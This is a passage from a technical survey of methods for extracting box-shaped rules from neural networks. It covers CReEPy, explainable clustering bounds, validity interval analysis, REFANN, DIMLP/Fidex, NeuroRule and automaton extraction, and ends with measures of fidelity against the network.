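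The pseudocode averages the error rates of the two parts without weighting them by size. Suppose a region has 1,000 cases. One candidate box holds 10 cases with no errors and leaves 990 with an error rate of 30%, so the average is 15%. Another divides the region into halves with error rates of 16% each. CREAM chooses the first and gets 297 cases wrong instead of 160. Weighting each error rate by the number of cases in that part would solve this.

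### CReEPy and its ordered rules

ExACT and CREAM can extract rules from a black box when its predictions are used as the labels. Sabbatini and Calegari (2023), in *Unveiling Opaque Predictors via Explainable Clustering*, do this with CReEPy. It replaces the output column of the training data with the black box's predictions, runs ExACT or CREAM on the result, and writes one Prolog rule per leaf, starting with the innermost box. Unlike TREPAN and GridEx, CReEPy queries the black box only on the training cases.

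By default, every rule has a condition on every feature. If the user supplies relevance scores and a threshold, CReEPy leaves less relevant features out of the rules. It does this after clustering, so dropping a condition enlarges a box it has already fitted.

For the Iris flowers, with only petal length left in, CReEPy's rules are:

- virginica if the petal length is between 4.75 and 6.90 centimetres
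- versicolor if it is between 2.90 and 6.90
- setosa if it is between 1.10 and 6.90

These rules form a list that is read in order: "If the petals are at least 4.75 centimetres long, it's a virginica. Otherwise, if they are at least 2.90, it's a versicolor. Otherwise, it's a setosa." Read separately, the rules contradict each other. A flower with 6-centimetre petals satisfies all three, and the last rule alone would make it a setosa. In order, the versicolor rule covers lengths from 2.90 to 4.75, and the setosa rule covers 1.10 to 2.90. Both regions are difference boxes. They are easy to work out with three rules on one feature, but with ten rules on five features, a reader would have to subtract nine boxes to understand the last rule.

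A version with two features also requires a petal width of 1.55 to 2.60 for virginica and 0.90 to 2.60 for versicolor. A flower with petals 5 centimetres long and 0.5 wide fails both tests, so the list classifies it as setosa, a species with short petals. The Iris data probably contain no such flower, but an outermost rule covers every unusual case the inner boxes leave out.

In *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) recognise that ordered rule lists are awkward for explaining single cases and plan to translate them into unordered rules. They also allow the last rule to become a default, as in their later method HEx, which keeps the nested boxes but not the clustering.

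### CReEPy's results

The Iris experiment again uses a seven-nearest-neighbours model as the black box. The table combines the main results of the 2023 and 2024 papers. The Jaccard score for a species is the number of flowers that both the rules and the black box assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

| Extractor | Rules | F1 against the black box | Jaccard score |
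|---|---|---|---|
| CReEPy with ExACT, one feature | 3 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| CReEPy with ExACT, two features | 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CReEPy with CREAM, one feature | 3 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| CReEPy with CREAM, two features | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| CART | 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ITER | 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| GridEx | 3 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The data set has only 150 flowers, so most of these differences amount to a few flowers. CReEPy does about as well as the others, and CREAM's more careful search does not visibly improve on ExACT's results.

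The regression experiments use the six StairwAI data sets on which GridREx did well in 2022. CReEPy ran with ExACT and linear outputs. Each entry gives the number of rules and the mean absolute error against the black box. The second column gives the black box's own error against the data.

| Data set (features) | Black box's own error | CReEPy | GridREx | GridEx | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
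| 1 (5) | 0.4 | 3 rules, 1.5 | 5 rules, 2.0 | 5 rules, 14.6 | 4 rules, 14.7 |
| 2 (1) | 4.1 | 2 rules, 3.3 | 5 rules, 3.2 | 5 rules, 14.7 | 4 rules, 17.0 |
| 3 (1) | 8.3 | 3 rules, 7.9 | 4 rules, 6.6 | 5 rules, 15.0 | 4 rules, 12.9 |
| 4 (5) | 1.5 | 4 rules, 26.8 | 4 rules, 24.6 | 5 rules, 28.6 | 4 rules, 25.1 |
| 5 (1) | 3.6 | 2 rules, 2.3 | 4 rules, 2.3 | 4 rules, 2.3 | 4 rules, 2.3 |
| 6 (1) | 0.8 | 2 rules, 0.7 | 5 rules, 0.7 | 5 rules, 3.1 | 4 rules, 3.8 |

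CReEPy produces fewer rules than GridREx on every data set except the fourth, where they tie. Its error is lower on the first, about the same on the second, fifth and sixth, and higher on the third and fourth. CReEPy's advantage on the first is doubtful, because GridREx reached an error of 1.5 with three rules there in the 2022 comparison and evidently needed better settings in 2023.

CART has a lower error than CReEPy on the fourth data set, with the same number of rules. On the fifth, the two methods match the black box equally well, but CART is slightly closer to the recorded values (4.5 against 4.7). CReEPy's large leads over CART elsewhere come mostly from its linear formulas. Sabbatini and Calegari report that CReEPy's predictions were far worse when it used constant outputs instead.

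None of the four extractors describes the black box well on the fourth data set. The black box is off by 1.5 on average, while CReEPy's rules are off by 26.6 when measured against the same data, so a reader who judged the black box by these rules would think its error was about 18 times larger than it is.

CReEPy also uses fewer rules partly because it can nest them. On the four data sets with a single feature, for example, two rules can cover three separate stretches when a small interval sits in the middle of a large one. GridREx would need three rules for the same stretches.

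CReEPy took less than half a second on 4,000 rows and less than 2 seconds on 10,000. The number of features made no visible difference, but the test stopped at five. A Gaussian mixture with unrestricted covariances estimates 15 variances and covariances per cluster for 5 features and 5,050 for 100, so the running time must soon grow as features are added.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a network outputs A for cases along the line segment from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.8) and B for equally many cases along the segment from (0, 0.2) to (0.8, 1). The line y = x + 0.1 separates the two groups. A Gaussian mixture can also find the groups, because its components can be long and tilted. But the box around each group measures 0.8 by 0.8, and the two boxes share a region of 0.8 by 0.6, which is 75% of each.

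If ExACT draws the box around A, the rules predict A for three quarters of the B cases as well. It can then continue inside that box. As long as the mixture keeps finding the two segments, each round corrects part of the last round's mistake:

| Rules | New innermost box (x; y) | Its output | Cases that match the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.8; 0 to 0.8 | A | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.6; 0.2 to 0.8 | B | 75% |
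| 4 | 0.2 to 0.6; 0.2 to 0.6 | A | 87.5% |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.4; 0.4 to 0.6 | B | 100% |

With the default depth of 2, ExACT stops at three rules and a 75% match. With nesting, five rules are enough for a perfect match (apart from single points on the edges), while disjoint boxes would take eight. But the five boxes alternate between A and B, and few readers would guess from them that the boundary is a straight line.

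This run assumes that an inner box takes over all the cases inside it, as in the ExACT paper's description of the steps. In the paper's pseudocode, the box gets only the cases from its own cluster. ExACT then finds only A cases in the box, measures no error, and stops at 62.5%.

A network's output can also change within a single cluster. For example, the incomes of 500 loan applicants might follow a bell curve centred on 900, with the network approving everyone above 900. A mixture fitted to the inputs finds one cluster. The box around it is the same as the current box, so ExACT discards it and returns a single rule, which is right for half of the applicants. If DBSCAN first removes a few outliers, ExACT draws a slightly smaller box inside the current one but gets no closer to the boundary at 900. CART would make its first split at 900.

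The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the mixture also uses the network's output as an extra column. If it does, the outcome may be different, because the jump between approval and refusal could separate the two halves. But the network's output would then determine the groups as much as the data do, which makes the argument about natural groups much weaker.

A network's answers often change between clusters. For example, a network that learns to tell setosa from the other irises will probably put its boundary in the gap between them, where mistakes are least likely. But in lending, pricing and medicine, the data usually has no gap at the income or blood pressure where the decision changes.

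A rule doesn't have to cover its whole cluster. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek and Somech, 2024) presents a program that generates rules for any finished clustering and scores them on three measures. Cluster coverage is the share of a cluster's cases that match the rule. Separation error is the share of matching cases that belong to other clusters. Conciseness is one divided by the number of conditions. For one cluster in the Adult census data, the program found the rule "age between 16 and 35 and education level between 4 and 13", which covers 92% of the cluster with a separation error of 4%.

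On the two segments, the full box around A has a cluster coverage of 100% and a separation error of 43%. The rule "y is below 0.2" has no separation error but covers only a quarter of A. Cluster-Explorer returns rules with different trade-offs between coverage and error, and the user chooses among them. The same program could describe a network if the network's classes replaced the clusters, though some cases would have no rule and others could have several.

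### What axis-parallel cuts cost

Theorists have studied how much a clustering suffers when each cluster has to be a box. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, set up the problem. They describe k clusters with a decision tree that has k leaves and tests one feature at a time, so no cluster needs more than k − 1 conditions, however many features there are. They measure a clustering by how far its cases lie from the centre c(x) of their cluster:

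- k-medians cost: the sum of |x₁ − c₁(x)| + … + |x_d − c_d(x)| over all cases
- k-means cost: the sum of (x₁ − c₁(x))² + … + (x_d − c_d(x))² over all cases

The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio, over all data sets, of the cost of the best tree to the cost of the best clustering of any shape. A price of 1 would mean that the best tree does as well as the best clustering on every data set.

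Dasgupta and colleagues also gave an algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), which starts from the centres of an ordinary clustering. At each step it considers the cuts that separate at least two centres and makes the one that separates the fewest cases from their own centre. It stops when every leaf has one centre. They proved that the k-medians objective for its trees is at most proportional to k times the optimum, and that the k-means objective is at most proportional to k² times the optimum. They also found data on which every tree's objective is at least proportional to log k times the optimum.

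Random cuts turned out to have a better guarantee. The Random Thresholds algorithm picks cuts at random among those that separate centres. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) conjectured that an algorithm of this kind increases the k-medians cost by a factor of at most

1 + H_{k−1} = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

and Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved it for Random Thresholds. The factor is an average over the random cuts. It is 2 for two clusters, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred.

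An example with three centres shows where the sum comes from. A case lies at the origin, its own centre is at distance 1 along one axis, and the other two centres are at a large distance D along two other axes. The first random cut is uniform over a total length of 1 + 2D, so it separates the case from its own centre with probability about 1/(2D). If it removes a distant centre instead, the next cut separates the case from its own centre with probability about 1/D. Either separation leaves the case with a centre at distance D. The expected distance is therefore about 1 + D/(2D) + D/D = 2.5, which is 1 + H₂.

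Gupta and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because some data sets force a factor close to ln k. For k-means the price is much higher:

| Clusters | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 clusters, d features | between 2 − 1/d and 2 | between 3(1 − 1/d)² and 4 |
| k clusters, known in 2020 | between the order of log k and k | between the order of log k and k² |
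| k clusters, since 2023 | about ln k | between the order of k and k ln ln k |

*SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still gives these as the best general bounds. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a proof by Algorithmist, an AI research agent, that a deterministic algorithm can reach the k-medians bound of 1 + H_{k−1} when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

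The worst-case bound is lower when the data has few features or the tree has extra leaves. Gupta and colleagues note that with d features, the tree's k-means error is at most about k^(1−2/d) times that of the best unrestricted clustering, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound grows slowly with k when there are only two or three features. Makarychev and Shan's *Explainable k-means. Don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!* (2021) reduces the factor to roughly log² k by allowing slightly more leaves than clusters, such as 110 leaves for 100 clusters. *ExKMC* (2020) also adds leaves, starting from IMM's tree, to lower the error.

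Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering Beyond Worst-Case Guarantees*, note that the price of explainability is close to 1 on several real data sets and explain this with an explainability-to-noise ratio. For each pair of clusters, this ratio is the squared distance between their means divided by the variance within the clusters, both measured on the feature that separates the means best. The ratio for the whole data set is that of the worst pair. When it is large, some tree has a k-medians cost close to that of the original clusters. Two compact clusters whose means are 0.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.05, have a ratio of 100. The two segments have a ratio of only 0.75, because their means differ by 0.2 on one feature and not at all on the other, and both groups are spread widely along both features.

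### Why a low cost doesn't mean high fidelity

These bounds concern distances to cluster centres and don't involve a neural network. Dasgupta and colleagues set out to explain the data, not a model's predictions. A tree can keep points close to their cluster centres but match a network's predictions poorly, or the reverse.

The two segments show that a tree can have a low mean squared distance and still have low fidelity. The best 2-means clustering groups the lower left halves of both segments together and the upper right halves together, so it doesn't separate the segments. Its mean squared distance is about 0.034, compared with 0.107 when each segment is its own cluster. A single cut at y = 0.5 comes within about 7% of that minimum, so the tree is nearly perfect by the theory's standard, but it matches the network on only 62.5% of cases.

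The reverse happens in an example that Dasgupta and colleagues use against ordinary decision trees. Two dense clusters of 500 points each lie around (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a third cluster has only two points, at (−2, v) and (2, v), with v very large. A standard tree algorithm such as ID3 first cuts between the two dense clusters, which also separates the two distant points from each other. With only three leaves, one distant point has to share a leaf with a dense cluster, so the points' total distance from their cluster centers grows without limit as v increases. If the three clusters were a network's classes, though, this tree would misclassify only one of the 1,002 points, a fidelity of 99.9%.

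SpEx comes closer to what rule extraction needs, because it can fit a tree to any given grouping, including one without centres. It links every pair of points in the same group and looks for cuts that break few of these links relative to the number on each side. In one example, k-means wrongly divides a pair of interlocking crescents, but other clustering methods find them, and a small tree can then describe them with few errors. A network's classes could also serve as the grouping. Argov and Wagner also report that CART fits trees poorly to clusterings of larger real data sets, although an earlier test on small ones had suggested the opposite.

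## Boxes and clusters taken from inside the network

The box methods described so far use only the network's outputs. Querying a network at a hundred points in a box doesn't establish with certainty what it outputs at the points in between. The weights can establish this, because they determine the output at every point. They can also be used to locate a boundary without searching for it, and the hidden activations can be used to identify cases that the network processes similarly. Most methods that use weights or activations, however, work only with a particular kind of network.

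### Proving that a whole box gets one answer

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) applies validity interval analysis to a robot arm. This method can prove that every input in a box gets the same class. It gives each unit an interval that must contain the unit's activation. To test a rule, it assumes that some input in the box gets a different class, then narrows the intervals until they stop changing or contradict each other. If they contradict each other, no such input exists and the rule is proved.

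Suppose that a single neuron decides on loans from an applicant's income x₁ and savings x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1:

y = σ(4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3)

The network approves the loan when y is above 0.5, that is, when the weighted sum in the brackets is above zero. The rule to test is "IF income is between 0.6 and 1 AND savings are between 0.4 and 1 THEN approve".

1. Assume that the neuron refuses someone in this box. The sum for that person is at most 0.
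2. Pass the intervals forward. The smallest sum in the box is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 − 3 = 0.2, and the largest is 3.
3. No sum can be at most 0 and at least 0.2, so the neuron approves everyone in the box.

If the box starts at an income of 0.4, the smallest sum is −0.6, so there is no contradiction. The analysis then works backwards from the condition for a refusal, 4x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. Since savings are at least 0.4, a refused applicant's income is at most 0.55, and since income is at least 0.4, their savings are at most 0.7. All refusals therefore lie in this smaller box, and the neuron approves everyone in the rest of the larger one.

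In a network with hidden layers, the analysis repeats both passes layer by layer. It finds the limits with linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum under linear constraints.

The analysis only tests rules, so a separate method has to propose them. Thrun's main method starts at a single case and enlarges a box around it in small steps, much as ITER does, but keeps each enlargement only if the enlarged box can still be proven. Proven boxes can overlap without contradicting each other, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. One can also start from the rule "everything is in class C" and split each box that fails, or test the rules of an ordinary decision tree.

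In the experiment, a network learned from 8,192 examples where the tip of a five-jointed robot arm is for given joint angles. A position is unsafe if it would put the tip below the table top. One proven rule says that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the other three do, and this covers 17.1% of all joint positions. But few rules were that general:

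| Rules | Share of all joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The paper's text says that 11 rules cover more than half, which doesn't fit these figures. The later boxes are tiny because they have to fit against a curved boundary between safe and unsafe. Thrun doubted that any technique would turn arbitrary networks into short and accurate rule sets.

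### Why the intervals loosen, and what verifiers add

The analysis never proves a false rule, but it can fail to prove a true one, because it handles each layer separately. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden ReLU units. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.)

h₁ = x₁,  h₂ = x₂,  h₃ = 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2

output = h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃

The output is always 2, so it is always above 1. To prove this by contradiction, the analysis assumes an output of at most 1. In the last layer, this limits h₃ to at most 0.5, but h₁ and h₂ can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the first layer, h₃ ≤ 0.5 means that x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, which doesn't rule out any value of x₁ or x₂ alone. No interval shrinks further, so the rule stays unproved. The intervals give the range of each unit, but they don't record that h₃ is low only when h₁ and h₂ are high.

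This loss compounds with depth. In a network without activation functions, one layer might turn a and b into s = (a + b)/2 and d = (a − b)/2, and the next might compute s + d and s − d, which equal a and b. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, so do s and d, but the intervals for s + d and s − d run from −2 to 2. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide.

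Current verifiers, programs that prove properties of networks, reduce the problem by carrying formulas as well as intervals through the layers. In the three-unit example, the output is x₁ + x₂ + 2 − (x₁ + x₂), which simplifies to 2. If a ReLU unit is on in part of the box and off in the rest, a verifier can treat the two cases separately. The network is linear within each combination of cases, so with enough time the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. But n such units can make 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a billion for 30 units.

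A verifier can prove that all inputs in a box get the same class, that a numerical output stays between two limits, or that a rule's linear formula stays within a chosen distance of the network's output. This is a stronger guarantee than the test with 459 random points that Havasi and colleagues use, which can miss a small region where the rule fails. Proofs are usually easier for small boxes, where fewer units switch on or off, but a readable list needs large ones. Most rules in a short surrogate list are only approximately true, so a verifier would find counterexamples to them.

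### Straight pieces instead of curves

Older networks use curved activation functions, which have no "on" and "off" states. REFANN replaces each curve with three straight pieces. *Opening the Neural Network Blackbox* (Setiono, Leow and Thong, 2000) first described the method, for regression networks with one hidden layer. The journal version is *Extraction of rules from artificial neural networks for nonlinear regression* (Setiono, Leow and Zurada, 2002).

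The curve is tanh(x), which rises from −1 to 1. The middle piece is the line y = x. The outer pieces touch the curve at ±m, where m is the largest weighted sum that the unit receives in the training data. The pieces meet at ±x₀:

x₀ = (tanh(m) − m(1 − tanh²(m))) / tanh²(m)

For m = 2, they meet at about 0.89. The approximation is worst there, since it gives 0.89 and the true value is 0.71.

A network with H hidden units now divides the input space into at most 3ᴴ regions and computes a single linear formula in each. REFANN produces one rule for every region that contains training cases. With eight hidden units there could be 6,561 regions, so it is best to prune the network first.

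The regions have slanted sides, because each unit switches pieces at a certain weighted sum of the inputs. As an optional last step, REFANN labels every training case with its region and has C4.5 describe the regions by conditions on single features. In an example with 209 computers, pruning leaves one hidden unit and two regions. The boundary between them is

3.00 × minimum memory + 2.69 × maximum memory + 258.10 × cache + 281.53 × maximum channels = 111,189

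C4.5 turns this into four rules and a default. Applied in order, the rules define a single box. A computer is in region 1 if its maximum memory is at most 24,000 and its cache is at most 142, and otherwise it is in region 2. The mean absolute error on the 21 test computers is 13.0 with either boundary, compared with 11.5 for the pruned network and 35.4 for ordinary linear regression.

Setiono and colleagues tested REFANN on ten data sets by tenfold cross-validation. These are five of the results, with errors measured against the recorded values:

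| Data set (rows; features) | Hidden units left | Rules | Network's error | Rules' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 (5,000; 10) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Computers (209; 6) | 2.0 | 5.1 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| Car fuel economy (392; 7) | 3.3 | 10.7 | 1.80 | 2.11 |
| Artificial 2 (5,000; 10) | 5.0 | 34.8 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Boston housing (506; 13) | 6.8 | 67.5 | 2.27 | 2.56 |

The rules predict worse than the pruned network on all ten data sets, by up to 21%. For Boston housing, there is about one formula for every six training rows, which is too many to summarize the data well. The paper doesn't report how closely the rules match the network's outputs.

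Setiono and colleagues also report that REFANN does at least as well as trees with linear leaves on every data set. But they took the tree results from another paper, and some are implausibly bad. On fuel economy, the linear trees have an error of 18.0, while ordinary linear regression has an error of 2.9 in their own worked example. So this comparison doesn't show that reading the weights is better than fitting a good tree.

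Chan (2020) uses N straight pieces for each unit instead of three. This follows the curve more closely but increases the number of possible regions to Nᴴ, where H is the number of hidden units. A network with five hidden units can have up to 243 regions with three pieces per unit and 3,125 with five pieces per unit.

### Boundaries built into the first layer

REFANN's regions become boxes only if C4.5 approximates them. Bologna and Pellegrini designed a network, the discretised interpretable multilayer perceptron (DIMLP), whose boundaries are already parallel to the axes. Each neuron in its first hidden layer receives only one input feature and uses a staircase activation function that approximates the usual smooth curve. The later layers are ordinary.

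In the simplest case, the staircase has one step. *Fidex* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where a first-layer neuron outputs 1 if x − 2 is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron multiplies this by 10 and subtracts 5, so its sum is 5 when x is above 2 and −5 when it isn't. The class therefore changes at x = 2. If the weight were 0 instead of 10, the step would remain but the class would never change, so the first layer shows only where class boundaries can be.

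With Θ steps between −5 and 5, a neuron with weight w and bias b can create boundaries only at

x = (−5 − b + 10k/Θ) / w,  for k = 0, 1, …, Θ

For w = 2, b = 1 and Θ = 50, these positions are 0.1 apart. Between them, the network's output does not change with x, so it is constant in every cell of a grid, and boxes can always describe the network exactly. This description is usually far too long, because 50 steps on each of four features make 51⁴ cells, about 6.8 million.

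Fidex searches for a short description that uses only these boundaries. Given one case, it starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that most improves fidelity on the training data. It stops when the rule matches the network on every training case it covers, or after a fixed number of steps. FidexGlo runs Fidex once for each training case, ranks the rules by how many cases they cover, and selects rules from the top of the ranking until the selected rules cover the whole training set. For a single network, the worst-case amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of features, while for the group's older algorithm it grew with the fourth power of the number of features.

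Bologna and colleagues tested this on ensembles of 25 DIMLPs, with ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation:

| Data set (rows; features) | Fidelity | Accuracy of networks | Accuracy of rules | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (683; 9) | 99.6% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Heart disease (270; 13) | 95.3% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 28.7 | 2.6 |
| Ionosphere (351; 34) | 98.0% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 23.0 | 2.3 |
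| Spam (4,601; 57) | 99.0% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 288.7 | 2.5 |

The fidelity is high, but Fidex checks the rules only on training cases, so they aren't guaranteed to match the network on new ones. A case can also satisfy rules for different classes. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) explains that the method then keeps only the rules for the class that the network predicts. This probably raises the measured fidelity, and a reader who has the rules but not the network can't resolve such conflicts. The older algorithm described the spam networks with 90 longer rules at almost the same fidelity, 98.8%.

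### Clusters of hidden activations

Clustering the inputs fails when the network's answer changes in the middle of a cluster. Hidden activations are a better material for clustering, because they already reflect how the network separates its cases. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, cluster them one unit at a time:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer, then remove connections for as long as it stays accurate enough.
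2. Go through the training cases and put each activation of a hidden unit into an existing cluster if it is within ε of that cluster's value. Otherwise start a new cluster.
3. Replace every activation with its cluster's mean. If the network becomes too inaccurate, repeat step 2 with a smaller ε.
4. List all combinations of cluster values and compute the network's output for each.
5. Find the inputs that produce each cluster value, and substitute them into the combinations to get rules about the inputs.

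Their main example has 1,000 invented people with nine attributes. A person belongs to group A if they are under 40 and earn 50,000 to 100,000, are 40 to 59 and earn 75,000 to 125,000, or are at least 60 and earn 25,000 to 75,000. The network has 87 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs, which should make 356 connections, although the paper gives 386. Pruning leaves 17 connections and three hidden units. With ε = 0.6, these units have three, two and three clusters, which makes 18 combinations to check. Five of them give group A. The substitution produces four box rules and a default, which together match the original definition exactly.

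C4.5 needed 18 rules for the same data, with untidy limits such as a salary of 98,469. But the comparison favours NeuroRule, because Lu and colleagues had already cut salary into bands of 25,000 and age into bands of ten years. This made every true boundary available as a yes/no input, whereas C4.5 had to find the boundaries itself. On a harder definition that also involves education, NeuroRule found five rules. Two were exactly right, but on the largest test set, 8% to 22% of the people each of the other three put in group A belonged in group B.

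### Recurrent networks as automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of activations, after each symbol. Here the boxes divide the space of possible states instead of the input space, and the result is a finite automaton: a fixed set of states with arrows that say which state follows after each symbol. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut the range of each of N state neurons into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ boxes. The extraction then explores them:

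1. The box that contains the network's initial state becomes the automaton's first state.
2. From there, feed the network each possible symbol and note the box it moves to.
3. Draw an arrow to that box. If the box is new, it becomes another state of the automaton.
4. Repeat this for every new state until all arrows lead to known boxes.
5. Merge states that behave identically.

In one example, a network with two state neurons learned to accept strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine boxes, and the extraction visits six. The merged automaton accepts exactly the right strings. An automaton for this task needs four states, three to track whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two 0s, and one for strings that already contain three 0s in a row.

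The automaton is still an approximation, because the extraction continues only from the first network state to reach each box, and another state in the same box might lead to a different box. The user therefore starts at q = 2 and raises q by one until the automaton classifies all training strings correctly.

For the main experiment, Omlin and Giles made up a random automaton with ten states and trained 25 networks on each of five sets of strings it had labelled. The table gives the average errors on 1,000 new strings of length 100:

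| Training strings | Networks' error | Extracted automata's error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.2% | 42.9% |
| 100 | 48.5% | 38.5% |
| 300 | 26.2% | 12.0% |
| 700 | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 0.02% |

The automata perform better than the networks they were extracted from, so they are not accurate descriptions of those networks. With 1,000 training strings, an automaton must disagree with its network on at least about 4.6% of the long strings. The network's state drifts as a string gets longer, and the automaton does not reproduce this fault.

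Equal intervals can split a tight group of states, just as GridEx's slices can split a group of cases. Other researchers have clustered the recorded states with k-means instead. The resulting regions follow the data, but they are not boxes, and the user has to choose the number of clusters.

### Deep networks and recent methods

In their 2025 paper on HEx, Sabbatini and Calegari count eight decompositional and three pedagogical extractors from the preceding two years. They regret the trend toward decompositional extractors because it ties extractors to one kind of model. Six of the eight are for neural networks, and one of those requires exactly four layers. The objection applies less to DIMLPs, because Bologna's group can rewrite random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as DIMLPs.

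Deep networks are a problem for older methods such as NeuroRule, which are designed for a single hidden layer. ECLAIRE treats every hidden layer as a new table of data. For each layer, it trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the activations. It then replaces the conditions on hidden units with conditions on the inputs and merges the results into one rule set. This avoids listing combinations of activations, but the rules at both stages are learned approximations, and the resulting sets can be complex. *Integration of local and global features explanation with global rules extraction* (Contreras, Schumacher and Calvaresi, 2022) combines ECLAIRE with methods for ranking features.

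*Fidex and FidexGlo* applies the DIMLP idea to image networks by adding a fixed staircase layer directly after the input. On handwritten digits, with 60,000 training images, the rules reached an average fidelity of over 96%. A 16-layer network with two added layers classified 48 × 48 photographs of faces as happy or not happy, and the rules' fidelity to it was 93.1%. This second figure is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not happy" would be right for 75% of the test photographs.

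Each condition in these rules concerns the brightness of one pixel. One rule for happy faces has conditions on pixels around the mouth and teeth, and it covers only 27 of the 7,215 happy training photographs. The choice of pixels is partly random, so another run could pick out different ones. An image of 64 × 64 pixels with 255 brightness levels per pixel has over a million possible boundaries, and Fidex saves time by ignoring a random share of them. For the faces, it skipped 90% of the pixels and 90% of the boundaries at each step.

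*Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, by Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, adds conditions on small patches of the image to make such rules more meaningful. These conditions use class probabilities that a trained model assigns to a patch, so a reader can see which part of the image matters but still depends on a black box to know whether the condition holds. The Łukasiewicz networks proposed in 2026 make the whole architecture readable, not just the first layer as in DIMLPs.

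## Fidelity and coverage

Fidelity measures how well the box rules' answers match the network's, and coverage measures how many inputs fall inside at least one box and so get an answer. Papers usually report each as a single number, but both depend heavily on which inputs the researchers test.

### Measuring agreement with the network

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and g(x) the output of the rules. For classification, the usual measure of fidelity is the agreement rate, the share of test cases for which g(x) = f(x). For regression, researchers mostly use two measures:

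mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|

R² = 1 − Σ (g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here n is the number of test cases and f̄ is the network's mean output on them. The same formulas measure predictive accuracy when the recorded values replace f(xᵢ).

The agreement rate can mislead when one class is rare. If a network approves 5 loan applicants out of 100, the rule "refuse everyone" agrees with it 95% of the time but misses every approval. The F1 score for approvals, with the network's answers counted as the truth, is 0 for this rule. Bastani and colleagues use F1 for problems with two classes and the agreement rate for those with more. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists fidelity for each class and fidelity for single rules. The latter is useful to someone who wants to rely on only one box.

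In regression, the mean absolute error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the network's output varies. In the 2021 experiments of Sabbatini and colleagues, the predictions of GridEx's rules differed from the network's output by 0.38 on average for wine quality and by 2.61 for the power plant. Yet R² was lower for wine quality (0.46) than for the power plant (0.96), because the network gives nearly all wines similar scores.

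Class labels also don't show how confident the network is, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as a yes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, therefore compares probabilities, using the mean squared difference between surrogate and network. To normalize this error, Burger divides it by the error of a simple reference predictor, also measured against the network, and subtracts the result from 1. If the reference always predicts the network's mean output, the score is R².

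### Fidelity and accuracy

If a network classifies 90 of 100 cases correctly in a two-class problem, and a surrogate agrees with the network on 90 of the 100, the surrogate could be right on anywhere from 80 to 100 cases.

With two classes, a surrogate that disagrees with the network must give the other answer. So it is wrong wherever it disagrees with a correct network, and right wherever it disagrees with a mistaken one. If k of the 10 disagreements fall on the network's 10 errors, the surrogate loses 10 − k of the network's right answers and gains k of its own:

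90 − (10 − k) + k = 80 + 2k

If a network classifies 90 of 100 two-class cases correctly and its surrogate disagrees with it on 10 cases, the surrogate's accuracy depends on k, the number of those disagreements that fall on the network's errors. The surrogate is right 80 times when k = 0 and all 100 times when k = 10. If the disagreements are unrelated to the network's errors, the expected value of k is 1, which gives 82 right answers. In general, if the network's accuracy is a and the surrogate's fidelity is φ, the surrogate's accuracy lies between |a + φ − 1| and 1 − |a − φ|.

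A surrogate can also be about as accurate as the network and still make different mistakes. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, trained small networks on four tables and fitted decision trees to their predictions with a simplified TREPAN that made no extra queries. On a table rating cars as acceptable or not, the network was right 96.2% of the time and the tree 96.0%, and they agreed on 95.1% of the test cases. On the cases the network got wrong, they agreed only 38.5% of the time. These percentages fit a test set of 346 cars, with 17 disagreements. The tree was right in 8 of them and wrong in 9, so it was nearly as accurate as the network but reproduced only 5 of the network's 13 errors.

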